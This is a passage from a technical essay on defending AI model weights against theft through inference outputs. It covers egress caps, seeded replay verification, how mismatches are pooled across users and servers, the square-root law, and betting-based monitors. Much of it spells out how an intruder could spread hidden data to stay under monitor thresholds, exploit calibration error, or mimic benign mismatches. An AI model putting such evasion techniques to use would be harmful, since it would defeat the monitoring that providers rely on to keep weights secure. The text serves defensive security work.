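The formula also assumes that each day brings an independent chance of catching the thief, but a monitor that misses a technique one day will probably miss it the next. If there is a one in five chance that the monitor can't detect the thief's technique, even the 6,000-day theft has at least a 20% chance of success, rather than the 0.25% the formula gives.

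The figure of 200,000 accounts is a guess at how many a thief could run before someone noticed. As a rough check, Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign collected about 6 GB a day at its peak through some 3,500 accounts, which is what 200,000 accounts would receive at ten pages a day each. The volume Brown and colleagues assume is therefore realistic, although a thief could reach it with far fewer, much busier accounts.

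Finally, the formula counts a theft as a success even if it takes 16 years, by which time the model would be worthless to a competitor. If a model's commercial value halves every six months, a copy that arrives after 188 days is worth slightly less than half as much as one stolen today. After allowing for the 17% chance of detection, the thief can expect about 40% of the model's current value. Delay matters less to a thief who wants help with biological or chemical weapons, because a model that can give such help can still give it after a better model comes out. Anthropic tightened its security because someone with stolen weights could run the model without safeguards and get this kind of help.

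### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

In the discussion below *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, the post's author divides thefts into three kinds by speed. A fast theft ends before a person can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have made the stolen one irrelevant.

| Speed | What the defence must achieve | What that means for the fictional provider's 72 GB |
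| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Make the theft last longer than the team's response time, without relying on anyone's decision | A cap of 24 GB a day if the team needs three days to respond |
| Intermediate | Detect the thief and cut them off before the copy is complete | A 19% chance of detection per day, to catch 95% of two-week thefts |
| Slow | Keep the total that leaks during the model's useful life below the smallest useful copy | Less than 100 MB of hidden data a day for two years |

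Egress limits, which cap outgoing data, are meant to slow fast thefts to an intermediate speed. If an intruder controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of a 1 TB model's weights from each, every server has to send only 100 MB. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can do that in less than a second, which is too fast for any security team to react. A separate cap on each server would have to be extremely low to prevent this, so the provider needs one cap on everything that leaves the data centre. The author argues that such a cap is also easy to check, because it needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable that can't carry more than the cap allows. Greenblatt suggests using several independent devices to count the outgoing data, so that an intruder would have to compromise all of them.

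The fictional provider can't lower its cap to 24 GB a day through text compression alone. Compressing its traffic tenfold would allow a cap of 100 GB a day, and a thief who filled the link could take the 72 GB in 17 hours. With twentyfold compression, the theft would take 35 hours. The team must therefore be able to notice a takeover and shut down the link within a day or so, including at weekends. Noticing should be the easier of the two, because a thief who fills the link also cuts off every customer.

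An intermediate theft is less conspicuous, and whether it succeeds depends on detection. The 19% daily chance of detection in the table is nearly 200 times what Brown and colleagues assume. If the theft took 188 days, a daily chance of 1.6% would catch 95% of thieves, so anything that slows the transfer also makes thieves easier to catch.

Turning an intermediate theft into a slow one is much harder. The fictional provider would have to limit the leak to 100 MB a day, which is 0.01% of its traffic and about one-fiftieth of Rinberg and colleagues' ceiling of 0.5%. Without compression, the thief would need the full terabyte, and the limit would be about 1.4 GB a day, or 0.14% of traffic, still below the ceiling. The ceiling is a worst case and a real thief would probably manage less, but the published guarantee alone doesn't provide two years of protection.

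## How an attempt can be spread over tokens, users, GPUs and time

Which thieves a security team can catch depends on the unit over which it pools mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a unit, because none is right for every intruder. One might alter all the tokens sent to one user, another the first token sent to each of many users, and another everything that one GPU produces.

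The team also has to choose a statistic to summarize the token scores. In the scoring method of Karvonen and colleagues, a token that matches the replay scores zero, and a mismatch scores higher the less plausible it is. If 1% of honest tokens mismatch, the 90th percentile of the scores is zero, and it stays at zero until more than a tenth of the tokens are mismatches. A team that uses the 90th percentile is therefore assuming that an intruder will alter many tokens to get data out quickly. The mean rises with every alteration, but only slightly. A single implausible token can raise the maximum, but honest servers produce those too. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the most suspicious score possible. At that rate, a rule based on the maximum would flag about 40% of honest 500-token responses.

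### The arithmetic of pooling

The following calculation is an illustration. It uses an invented benign mismatch rate of 1% and a simple monitor that only counts mismatches.

If honest tokens mismatch independently with probability $p$ = 0.01, then $n$ tokens contain $pn$ mismatches on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the count is 4 standard deviations above average. An intruder can then add about

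$$4\sqrt{np(1-p)} = 4\sqrt{0.0099\,n} \approx 0.4\sqrt{n}$$

altered tokens before the expected count reaches the alarm threshold. The fictional provider sends 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens a day, so if the team pools all of them, about 200,000 altered tokens a day stay hidden. If it divides the traffic into $k$ equal units and judges each one separately, the total becomes

$$k \times 0.4\sqrt{n/k} = 0.4\sqrt{nk}$$

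With a million equal users, the intruder can hide a thousand times as much. The table also assumes the provider has 10,000 equally loaded servers.

| Pooling unit | Tokens per unit per day | Alterations hidden in one unit | Alterations hidden across all units | False alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 200,000 | 200,000 | One in about 86 years |
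| Server | 25 million | 2,000 | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.3 |
| User | 250,000 | 200 | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 32 |
| Response | 500 | 9 | 4.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | Over 300,000 |

Rinberg and colleagues note that a mismatched token can carry as many bits as it takes to pick one entry from the whole vocabulary, which is about 16. At 2 bytes per altered token, pooling all traffic limits the leak to 400 KB a day, and the 72 GB of compressed weights would take almost 500 years. Judging users separately allows 400 MB a day, enough to finish in six months. (An intruder could squeeze in somewhat more by also using the positions of the altered tokens to carry information.)

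Pooling all traffic works much worse than counting each user's tokens separately when an intruder uses a single account. The intruder could alter about 200,000 of that user's 250,000 tokens before the provider-wide count reached its threshold. The count for that user would reach its own threshold after 200 altered tokens.

An intruder who adds exactly 4 standard deviations' worth of mismatches is also unlikely to stay hidden for long, because they have a 50% chance of setting off the alarm each day and a 97% chance over five days. To last for months, they would have to stay well below the limit.

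However, real mismatches cluster, which helps the intruder. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed 250 honest responses from OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, and found an average of 5.5 mismatches per response, yet 13% of the responses had none. If the mismatches were independent and the responses equally long, only about 0.4% would have none. Some of this clustering must come from differences in length, but the clustering still makes the daily count noisier than the formula assumes. If mismatches came in bunches of ten, the intruder could hide about three times as many alterations.

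### Five ways to spread the same theft

#### All the tokens of one user

This pattern needs only one partner with one account, but the intruder has to control the servers that answer that account. If the provider distributes requests evenly over 10,000 servers, an intruder on one of them would see almost none of the partner's requests. The pattern therefore suits an intruder who has compromised software that all the servers share, or who can route requests to a particular machine.

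If an attempt sends its data to a single account, a count per account exposes it, but the provider-wide total misses it. The team can then limit how much text that account receives. Rinberg and colleagues suggest making the limit stricter as the number of suspicious tokens rises, and verifying customers' identities so that the account holder can't just open another account. They also recommend contacting the user, since unusual but honest work can cause false alarms. The team should also find out which machines produced the flagged responses, because limiting the account leaves the sender in place.

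#### A few tokens from each of many users

Data hidden in a stranger's response is useless to the intruder unless a partner can read it. The partner therefore needs many accounts, or access to someone who already collects other people's responses, such as a reseller that saves its customers' conversations. Brown and colleagues describe a thief who uses 200,000 accounts a day and may own more, rotating them to imitate ordinary usage.

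Each of those accounts receives ten pages a day, or about 7,500 tokens. Testing each account separately would allow about 35 altered tokens per account, or 7 million in total. That is 14 MB a day, compared with the 600 MB that Brown and colleagues assume. The test would greatly slow the thief but would not identify any account. Pooling all traffic would easily expose the same theft, because 7 million is 35 times the provider-wide limit. If the thief always alters the first token, counting first tokens separately would be even more sensitive.

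No single account has done enough to justify suspending it, and suspending everyone would punish honest customers. The team can break the excess down by server, software version and account creation date until it finds a group that contains most of the excess. Meanwhile, the gateway can hold back responses that fail the replay and have the server generate them again, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest.

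#### Everything from one GPU

Large models usually run on several GPUs at once, so the practical unit is the server. Using a single compromised server is the easiest pattern for the intruder, who needs to break into only one, but it is harder for the outside partner. An account that receives 500 responses a day from 10,000 equally busy servers gets a response from the compromised server about once every 20 days. The partner therefore needs thousands of accounts, unless the provider sends each continuing conversation back to the same server.

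An intruder could alter 200,000 tokens on one server, raising its mismatch rate from 1% to about 1.8%, without reaching the provider-wide threshold. Tests on individual users also miss this pattern when each user gets only a few responses from that server. Counting mismatches per server exposes it, if the team compares servers with the same type of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues set their baseline by combining honest runs on two types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this made the range of normal behaviour so wide that they had trouble detecting a slightly wrong temperature setting. When the server and the verifier used the same type of GPU, detection was about as good as for the smaller Llama model.

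The team can take the suspicious server out of service and examine it while the others handle its traffic. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, so the threshold can be fairly low. Many true alarms will come from faults rather than attacks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

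#### Many servers at once

This requires control of something the servers share, such as the system that installs their software. It allows the fastest theft. Sending out 72 GB in a day requires each of the 10,000 servers to leak 7.2 MB. At 2 bytes per altered token, each server has to alter about a seventh of its output.

A team that only compares servers with one another would find nothing wrong, because every server would have the same mismatch rate of about 15%. The team needs a fixed baseline from before the attack. After one second of traffic, the excess mismatches over that baseline would be more than 2,000 standard deviations. The main constraint is the delay before the verifier replays the responses, because another 3 GB leaves every hour.

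Here the team has to stop egress, or hold every response until it passes the replay, and then restore the servers from trusted software. Isolating individual machines would not help. Either measure affects every customer, so the alarm that triggers it should have a much higher threshold than 4 standard deviations. With an excess this large, a threshold of 100 standard deviations would barely reduce detection.

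#### A slow leak over months

A patient intruder needs access that survives software updates, password changes and hardware replacements, and a partner whose accounts last just as long. Daily tests miss an attempt spread over many days because each test starts again from zero. Over 200 days, separate provider-wide daily tests would allow 40 million altered tokens (200,000 a day), while one test on the running total would allow about 2.8 million (200,000 × √200). The monitor of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues similarly accumulates evidence across responses.

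A running total is hard to maintain, though, because any change to the software or hardware can change the benign mismatch rate, which the team then has to measure again. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume a calibration period when the server is known to be uncompromised. If the intruder is already active then, their alterations become part of the baseline. It is safer to calibrate on a freshly installed machine that only the team can reach.

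A slow leak gives the team time to investigate before it acts. Regularly reinstalling every server from a trusted copy also helps, even without an alarm, because it may force the intruder to break in again. None of this protects a 256-bit key, which an intruder can leak by altering 16 tokens at 16 bits each.

### The square-root law

The square root in these formulas is older than language models. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, imagined a criminal who hides data in some of the pictures on a hard disk, and investigators who have an imperfect test for a single picture and must combine the results for all of them. Ker compared three ways to combine them, and the criminal's best reply was different for each:

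| How the investigators combine results | The criminal's best reply |
| --- | --- |
| Count the pictures with a positive reading | Fill a few pictures completely |
| Average the readings | Any spread is equally good |
| Test whether hidden data explains the readings better than chance | Spread a small amount thinly over all pictures, but concentrate a large amount in a few |

The problem that Rinberg and colleagues describe is general. The result for counting also applies to a monitor that counts mismatches. Such a monitor counts a very implausible token the same as one that nearly tied with the expected token, so an intruder does best to put as much data as possible into each alteration.

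With all three methods, the amount that the criminal could safely hide grew only as the square root of the number of pictures, provided that the test for a single picture didn't produce extreme errors too often. This is because honest variation partly cancels out as the number of pictures grows, while the hidden data doesn't. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) presents a formal version, the square-root law of steganographic capacity, in which a hider changes about $m$ of $n$ independent random bits. As $n$ grows, investigators can eventually detect the changes with any accuracy they like if $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, but every possible detector eventually becomes useless if $m$ grows more slowly. For the fictional provider, a hundred times the traffic would let an intruder safely hide only ten times as much data.

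The law has conditions:

- The hider can't imitate innocent data exactly. If they can, their changes are undetectable, and the amount they can hide grows in proportion to the traffic.
- The detector knows what innocent data looks like. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, derived a parallel law for a detector whose knowledge is imperfect.
- The pieces of data are independent, or depend on one another only in a limited way. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the law to data in which each piece depends on the one before.

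Even where the square-root law seems to apply, the exponent can differ. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes image tests in which capacity grew with an exponent of about 0.85 instead of 0.5, apparently because some images barely react to hidden data.

### Two ways the law fails for an inference server

#### A small error in the benign rate

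Suppose the team believes that the benign mismatch rate is 1.00% when it is really 0.99%. The intruder can add mismatches equal to 0.01% of all tokens without pushing the count above what the team expects. This is 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> mismatches a day, 125 times the 200,000 that the formula allows. If the true rate is instead 1.01%, an honest provider's daily count will be about 500 standard deviations too high, and the alarm will go off every day.

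Ker had the same problem with pictures. The detector's average error was only 0.00018 on the main set of photographs, but 0.005 or more on some other kinds of image, enough to cause many false alarms in any large pooled test. A constant error of that size looks the same as a little data hidden in every picture. Ker's remedies were to calibrate the detector on the kind of picture being tested, or to decide how large the error could be on pictures with no hidden data and subtract that amount, which makes small leaks undetectable.

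Random noise grows with the square root of the traffic, while a calibration error grows in proportion to it. With an error of 0.01 percentage points, the two are equal at 16 million tokens:

$$0.0001\,n = 0.4\sqrt{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 1.6 \times 10^7$$

The fictional provider sends that many in less than six seconds, but a single user takes about two months to receive as many. Provider-wide pooling is therefore much less powerful than the table suggests, while tests on individual users lose little power.

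At 2 bytes per alteration, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated mismatch rate would let an attacker take out 50 MB a day, half the 100 MB daily limit for keeping the theft of the 72 GB slow. An error of 0.05 points would allow 250 MB a day. Errors of this size are easy to make. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrated with 250 responses per model, or between 44,000 and 114,000 tokens. That was enough for their test, which doesn't rely on the overall mismatch rate. But a team that estimated the rate from samples of that size would typically have a random error of 0.02 to 0.05 points, even if every token were independent. Reducing the error to 0.01 points takes about a million tokens if the mismatch rate is 1%, and the team would have to repeat the measurement for each combination of model, hardware and software.

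#### Replacing mismatches instead of adding them

The formula also assumes that the intruder's mismatches add to the benign ones. A seed-aware intruder can instead encode data in the near-ties that rounding would otherwise decide. If they match the replay everywhere else, they can keep the overall mismatch rate at exactly 1%, which leaves the team no excess to detect, however many tokens it pools. All 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> of the day's mismatches could then be the intruder's, which at 16 bits each would be 5 GB a day.

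*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) gives a condition that explains this failure. The square-root law holds if no mixture of the signals a sender could transmit looks the same to an observer as silence. Here, silence corresponds to an honest server's pattern of 99% matches and 1% mismatches, which a sender can easily reproduce by mixing deliberate matches and mismatches in the same proportion. The condition therefore fails for a monitor that only counts mismatches, and the leak can grow in proportion to the traffic.

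The remedy is to measure how close the two leading candidates were at each mismatch, as well as counting mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that honest mismatches were common when the two were almost tied (10% to 40% of tokens, depending on the model) and very rare when one was far ahead (below 0.1%). An intruder would therefore have to keep to near-ties, which provide fewer positions and usually only two or three plausible tokens at each. The 5 GB figure would then be far too high, because it assumes a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

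### Checking a random sample

A provider doesn't have to replay every response. If a share $q$ of responses contain hidden data, the chance that a random sample of $m$ responses includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

For $q$ = 1%, a sample of 460 responses has a 99% chance of including at least one altered response. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that about 12,460 are enough to include at least 100 with the same confidence. The sample size needed depends on the share of altered responses and hardly at all on total traffic, so 12,460 is enough for a provider of any size. For the fictional provider, that is 0.0025% of a day's responses.

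A verifier can sample an altered response without recognising it, because a response with five benign mismatches and one deliberate one looks ordinary. This is why a team might need 100 altered responses or more. Sampling also weakens the pooled count. If the verifier replays a fraction $f$ of the traffic, the number of alterations that stay hidden rises from $0.4\sqrt{n}$ to $0.4\sqrt{n/f}$. Checking 1% of the traffic instead of all of it therefore lets the intruder hide ten times as many alterations, or 2 million altered tokens a day with provider-wide pooling.

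Detecting rare alterations takes a much bigger sample. If the intruder alters one response in a million, the verifier has to replay about 4.6 million a day, or nearly 1% of the traffic, for a 99% chance of including at least one altered response. This is still practical, because replaying a response is much faster than generating it. But if the intruder needs to alter only four responses to send out a key, a 1% sample has only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

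If the team replays a 1% sample of all traffic, it checks about five responses per user per day, which is too few to judge anyone individually. It could instead pick a random 1% of users each day and replay everything they receive. A thief who relies on one account would then have a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 100 days, and the verifier would have enough text to expose them. A thief who uses thousands of accounts is easier to catch by sampling all traffic, so splitting the checks between the two methods seems sensible.

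Random checks can also deter people. Rinberg and colleagues compare them to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. They argue that a provider doesn't need to catch every attempt if customers have lasting identities and the penalty is severe. Random checks might discourage an employee with a career to lose, but they will probably do less against a foreign agency with disposable accounts, and nothing against a thief who can finish in a single response.

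### Several pooling levels at once

If a team runs the provider-wide, server and user counts together, an intruder has to stay below all three limits. With the limits in the table, the intruder could alter at most 200,000 tokens a day, and would need at least 100 servers and 1,000 accounts to reach that total. An intruder who controls a single server could alter at most 2,000 tokens a day.

Testing at all three levels produces more false alarms. It involves about 1.01 million tests a day, which would produce 32 false alarms a day at a threshold of 4 standard deviations, nearly all of them about individual users. Suppose the team will accept one false alarm every 100 days and divides that rate equally among the levels. The thresholds become about 2.7 standard deviations for the whole provider, 5.0 for each server and 5.8 for each user. The limit per user rises from 200 altered tokens to about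 290, a small loss of sensitivity in exchange for eliminating almost all the false alarms. The provider-wide limit falls to about 135,000, although in practice the team would have to add an allowance for calibration error, which could easily be a hundred times as large.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine tests differently. Their monitor averages the evidence from seven versions of the same test, each sensitive to a different kind of mismatch. The average can never be less than a seventh of the strongest result, so not choosing one version in advance reduces the evidence by at most a factor of seven. Because evidence multiplies as an attack continues, this usually delays the alarm only somewhat.

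An intruder can still plan around added levels. Ker describes the contest between hider and detector as a game with no "pure" solution, meaning neither side has one fixed strategy that is best whatever the other does. A team could therefore vary its units unpredictably, for example by sorting users into new random groups each day and testing each group as a whole. An intruder who knows the method but not the day's groups can't tailor the alterations to them.

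Pooling by user also requires records on every customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing the counts under pseudonyms that change after each short period, and looking more closely only when a count is high. But the defender then can't add up one user's counts over several months, so more frequent changes make it easier for a patient thief to keep using the same account.

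## What a monitor of outgoing responses can guarantee

Pooling determines which thefts a monitor notices, but a provider also needs to know how much a thief could take unnoticed. A monitor can guarantee that it will catch an attempt, or that an attempt it misses can carry only a little data, and it can provide either guarantee without the other. For example, a monitor may catch nearly every theft within a week, but that doesn't help a provider whose weights could be gone in a day. A monitor can also limit a theft without ever raising an alarm, by blocking every response except the few that an honest server could have produced. Rinberg and colleagues want both guarantees, so that an attacker must either risk detection or leak too slowly for the theft to be worthwhile.

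### Filters that only read the text

The simplest monitors look at a response and nothing else. A format filter checks that the response really is text, which blocks raw weight files. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising the text is. If the model gives the tokens of a response the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_\ell$, the average surprise in bits is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log_2 p_t$$

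and the perplexity is $2^H$. Weights written out as random characters would have an enormous perplexity, and Karvonen suggested in 2024 that providers could detect them this way.

Both filters stop a careless thief, but a careful one hides the data in the choice between words that the model might have used anyway. If the thief picks each word about as often as the model would, the text reads normally and has a normal perplexity.

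A better filter wouldn't solve this. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. If ordinary cryptography works, data can be hidden in text so that a filter that flags a share $\alpha$ of honest text flags the text with hidden data hardly more often. The hidden message can be nearly as long as the text's unpredictability allows. The method in the proof may need impractically much computation, but Rinberg and colleagues say that published methods for language models already come close to that limit.

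So a filter can't catch this attacker. The unpredictability of ordinary text limits how much data the attacker can send out, but the limit is too high to be useful. Judging by Fabien Roger's compression experiment, it is roughly 1 bit per token. For the fictional provider, that is 31 GB a day, enough to send out the 72 GB of compressed weights in less than three days.

Karvonen and colleagues showed that a test of average surprise is easy to fool, although they studied a cheating provider rather than a thief. They ran Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until the average surprise matched that of the proper model. Detectors based on average surprise then did little better than chance, but a score that used the seed still distinguished the two models.

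The theorem also suggests why the seed helps. A sender can hide more when honest responses are harder for the monitor to predict. A monitor that has the seed can nearly always determine which word the server should have picked, whereas one that only reads the text can't distinguish it from other plausible words.

### Log, replay, score, classify

Inference verification starts with the gateway's log of prompts, responses and seeds. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the seeds let a team verify any logged request later, so a team that discovers a break-in in June can check the responses from May.

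The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished response through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass, which gives it the logits at every position. Because each position's logits are conditioned on the text the server sent, an early mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparison at later positions.

Next, the verifier scores each token. With the Gumbel-Max trick, a candidate's total is its logit $z_i$ plus its seeded noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and the verifier can compute the same noise. Let $\hat{t}$ be the token with the highest total in the replay and $t^*$ the one that the server sent. The score of Karvonen and colleagues is the gap between them:

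$$\delta = (z_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The gap is zero when the tokens match. If the sampling settings should have excluded the server's token, the gap is infinite, and the researchers replace it with a fixed maximum so that one such token can't dominate an average.

Rinberg and colleagues turn the gap into an estimate of how likely it is that numerical noise explains the token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write this score as

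$$s = \ln \Phi\left(\frac{-\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise. Here is an invented example for the text "The hikers camped beside the", with $T$ and $\sigma$ both set to 1:

| Candidate | Logit | Seeded noise | Total | Gap | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
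| river | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 | −0.69 |
| lake | 4.60 | 0.69 | 5.29 | 0.01 | −0.70 |
| glacier | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 4.50 | −7.2 |

The verifier expects "river". If the server sent "lake", rounding could easily be the reason. Rounding is a very unlikely explanation for "glacier".

The team has to decide how low a score it will accept. A threshold of −5 allows gaps of up to about 3.5 when $\sigma$ = 1, but only 0.035 when $\sigma$ = 0.01. The stricter setting can work when the server and the verifier have the same hardware. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B on matching H200 GPUs, about 99.9% of honest tokens had a gap of 0.01 or less. When the original run used an older A100, about 1% had a gap of 0.61 or more, so the stricter setting would have rejected at least that share.

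The score alone produces too many false alarms, because a few honest tokens get the worst score possible. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also look at the token's rank, meaning its position when the candidates are in order of their logits before the seeded noise. Most honest tokens are in roughly the top 16. The score and the rank together give three classes:

| Class | Condition | Most data that one token can hide |
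| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | The score reaches the threshold | Depends on how many candidates reach it, often zero |
| Suspicious | The score is too low, but the rank is within a cutoff such as 8 | 3 bits for a cutoff of 8 |
| Dangerous | The score is too low and the rank is outside the cutoff | About 16 bits, a free choice from the vocabulary |

Another kind of check compares the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights this way. But the check doesn't help against hidden data, because it shows only that the right model processed the text. A compromised server could choose any text itself and then use the model to compute the correct activations for it.

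### A ceiling on what gets through

Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position $t$. If the set contains one token, the sender has no choice and can't convey anything. If it contains two, the sender can convey one bit. Over a whole response, the hidden data can't exceed

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

Suppose a verifier checks a 500-token response and accepts only one token at 490 positions, two at eight positions and four at the remaining two positions. The response can hide at most 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 12 bits, compared with 8,000 bits if the verifier accepted any token in the vocabulary at every position.

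This calculation's strength is that it assumes nothing about how the attacker encodes data. A real attacker would probably manage less than the ceiling. But the sets depend on the prompt, and the receiver chooses the prompts. Rinberg and colleagues say it is an open question how large the sets become when an attacker looks for the prompts and settings with the most near-ties. A ceiling that a team measures on ordinary conversations may therefore not hold for prompts chosen this way.

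The ceiling also covers only the responses that the verifier replays. At 1 bit per token, an unchecked 500-token response can hide a 256-bit key and still read naturally. Checking a random 1% of responses gives the provider a good chance of catching a long theft, but it doesn't limit the total amount leaked. To set a ceiling on that total, the provider must check every response, and to enforce it, the provider must hold each response until its check is complete. Because prefill is fast, checking every response might take roughly a tenth to a third as much computing as generating them.

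### The three theorems

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on hidden data, each with different assumptions about the seed.

The most general limit applies even if the sender and the receiver both know the seed. The team sets a threshold of $r$ bits of surprise per token, measured with the seed known. A response of $\ell$ tokens passes only if an honest server would produce it with a probability of at least $2^{-r\ell}$. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most $2^{r\ell}$ different responses can pass, and the sender can't convey more than $r$ bits per token by choosing among them. In the theft game, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most

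$$\varepsilon = \frac{2^{r\ell} - 1}{2^n}$$

With $r$ = 0.1 and 500 tokens, at most 2<sup>50</sup> different responses can pass the monitor. The chance of conveying a 256-bit key in one response is about 2<sup>−206</sup>, but six responses are enough to convey the whole key.

The same theorem includes an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, $\alpha = |\mathcal{T}|^\ell \cdot 2^{-r\ell}$, where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 2<sup>16</sup> tokens, this bound exceeds 1 at any threshold below 16 bits per token. It is therefore uninformative at the thresholds a team would want to use, so the team has to measure the false-alarm rate instead.

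The other two limits assume that the receiver doesn't know the seed. Let $p$ be the share of positions where the verifier would accept more than one token, and $q$ the number of tokens it would accept at such a position.

| What the provider must build | Why it restricts the sender | Most hidden data per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded replay only | Few responses pass | $r$ |
| A trusted machine that releases the randomness for one token at a time, after the server has committed to the previous token, and a seed longer than the response | The sender can't plan ahead, and the receiver can't tell which tokens carry data | Very low in principle |
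| Randomness that depends on a secret key and the text so far, and a minimum speed for the server | The sender has no time to search for a response with unusually many choices | Slightly more than $p \log_2 q$ |

If two tokens were acceptable at 2% of positions, the limit in the last row would be about 0.02 bits per token. The fictional provider would then leak at most about 625 MB a day, so leaking the uncompressed terabyte would take more than four years.

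The formula printed for releasing randomness one token at a time seems to contain a mistake. It treats a position where the sender has no choice as a reliably wrong signal, which a receiver could reverse. In fact, the receiver gets only random noise from these positions. A team shouldn't base a number on the formula until someone corrects it.

Rinberg and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to come close to the general limit. They consider the other two limits loose because it isn't clear how to encode data efficiently for a receiver who doesn't know the seed.

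### Under 0.5%, but of what?

To estimate the ceiling in practice, Rinberg and colleagues ran four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B) and collected responses of up to 500 tokens each to 500 prompts. For many combinations of threshold and rank cutoff, they calculated how many honest tokens the rule would wrongly classify as dangerous and how much data an attacker could hide. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling fell below 0.5% of the maximum, a slowdown of more than 200 times. This result is a calculated worst case for honest traffic on one model, since they didn't simulate an attack.

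The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10<sup>−2</sup> (1%) in the abstract, but as 10<sup>−2</sup>% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The second figure is more likely to be right, because the graphs show false positives in percent, and someone who read 10<sup>−2</sup> off that axis could easily have left out the percent sign in the abstract.

The difference matters a great deal to a provider because these rates are per token. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token responses contain a token that the rule classifies as dangerous, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%. Regenerating one response in 20 would be practical, but regenerating nearly all of them would not. The lower rate is also a rough estimate, since 0.01% of 250,000 tokens is only 25.

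The 200-fold slowdown compares the monitored attacker with one who can send any token at all, or about 16 bits per token. Half a percent of that is 0.08 bits per token, which for the fictional provider is 2.5 GB a day. (Taking 0.5% of the size of the text instead gives 5 GB, because a token takes up about 32 bits as text. The larger figure is the more cautious one for planning.)

An attacker who sends arbitrary tokens produces gibberish, which a perplexity filter or a customer would notice. A thief who already has to write natural text can hide about 1 bit per token, so a ceiling of 0.08 bits per token slows that thief by a factor of about 12. Inference verification is still much better than a filter, but for a provider that already runs a filter, adding verification would stretch a one-day theft to about 12 days, not 200.

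The ceiling was slightly worse for longer prompts (4,000 to 12,000 tokens). Using a rank cutoff consistently gave better results than the score alone.

### Collecting evidence without false alarms

A monitor that tightly limits how much data an attacker can leak may still be slow to detect the attack. An attacker who stays under the limit may leave so little evidence in each response that the monitor can detect them only over a long series of responses.

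Karvonen and colleagues simulated something similar when they tested for software bugs. In one test, the sampler worked properly for 99% of tokens and picked at random between the model's top two candidates for the remaining 1%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they couldn't distinguish the faulty sampler from honest traffic pooled from different GPUs by the average score. When they used only the most extreme 0.01% of scores, they could separate the two perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A thief who hid one bit in each altered token would have sent about 100 bits in that many tokens.

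If a team ran such a test every day with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag an honest server about once every 100 days. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues (October 2026) designed a monitor that a team can check after every response, for as long as it likes, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The monitor runs seven yes-or-no tests on each response. Each test checks for a mismatch at a position where the verifier's two leading candidates were at least a certain distance apart. This minimum distance ranges from zero, which counts every mismatch, to more than 2. Rounding is unlikely to cause a mismatch where the distance is large.

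The researchers used 125 honest responses to set the distances and another 125 to estimate how often the answer to each question is yes. Since this second sample could understate the true rate by chance, they used a cautious upper limit on that rate, $q$.

The rest works like betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each response that the answer will be yes. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier responses. The gambler's money is multiplied by

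$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If $q$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 5, a yes multiplies the money by 5.5 and a no halves it. On an honest server with a true rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler has no reason to expect a profit. If an attacker raises the rate to 50%, the money typically grows by about 66% per response and passes $200 after about 11 responses.

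By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets a favourable bet has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game lasts. The monitor raises its alarm at 200, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that one of the upper limits is too low, for a total of 1%.

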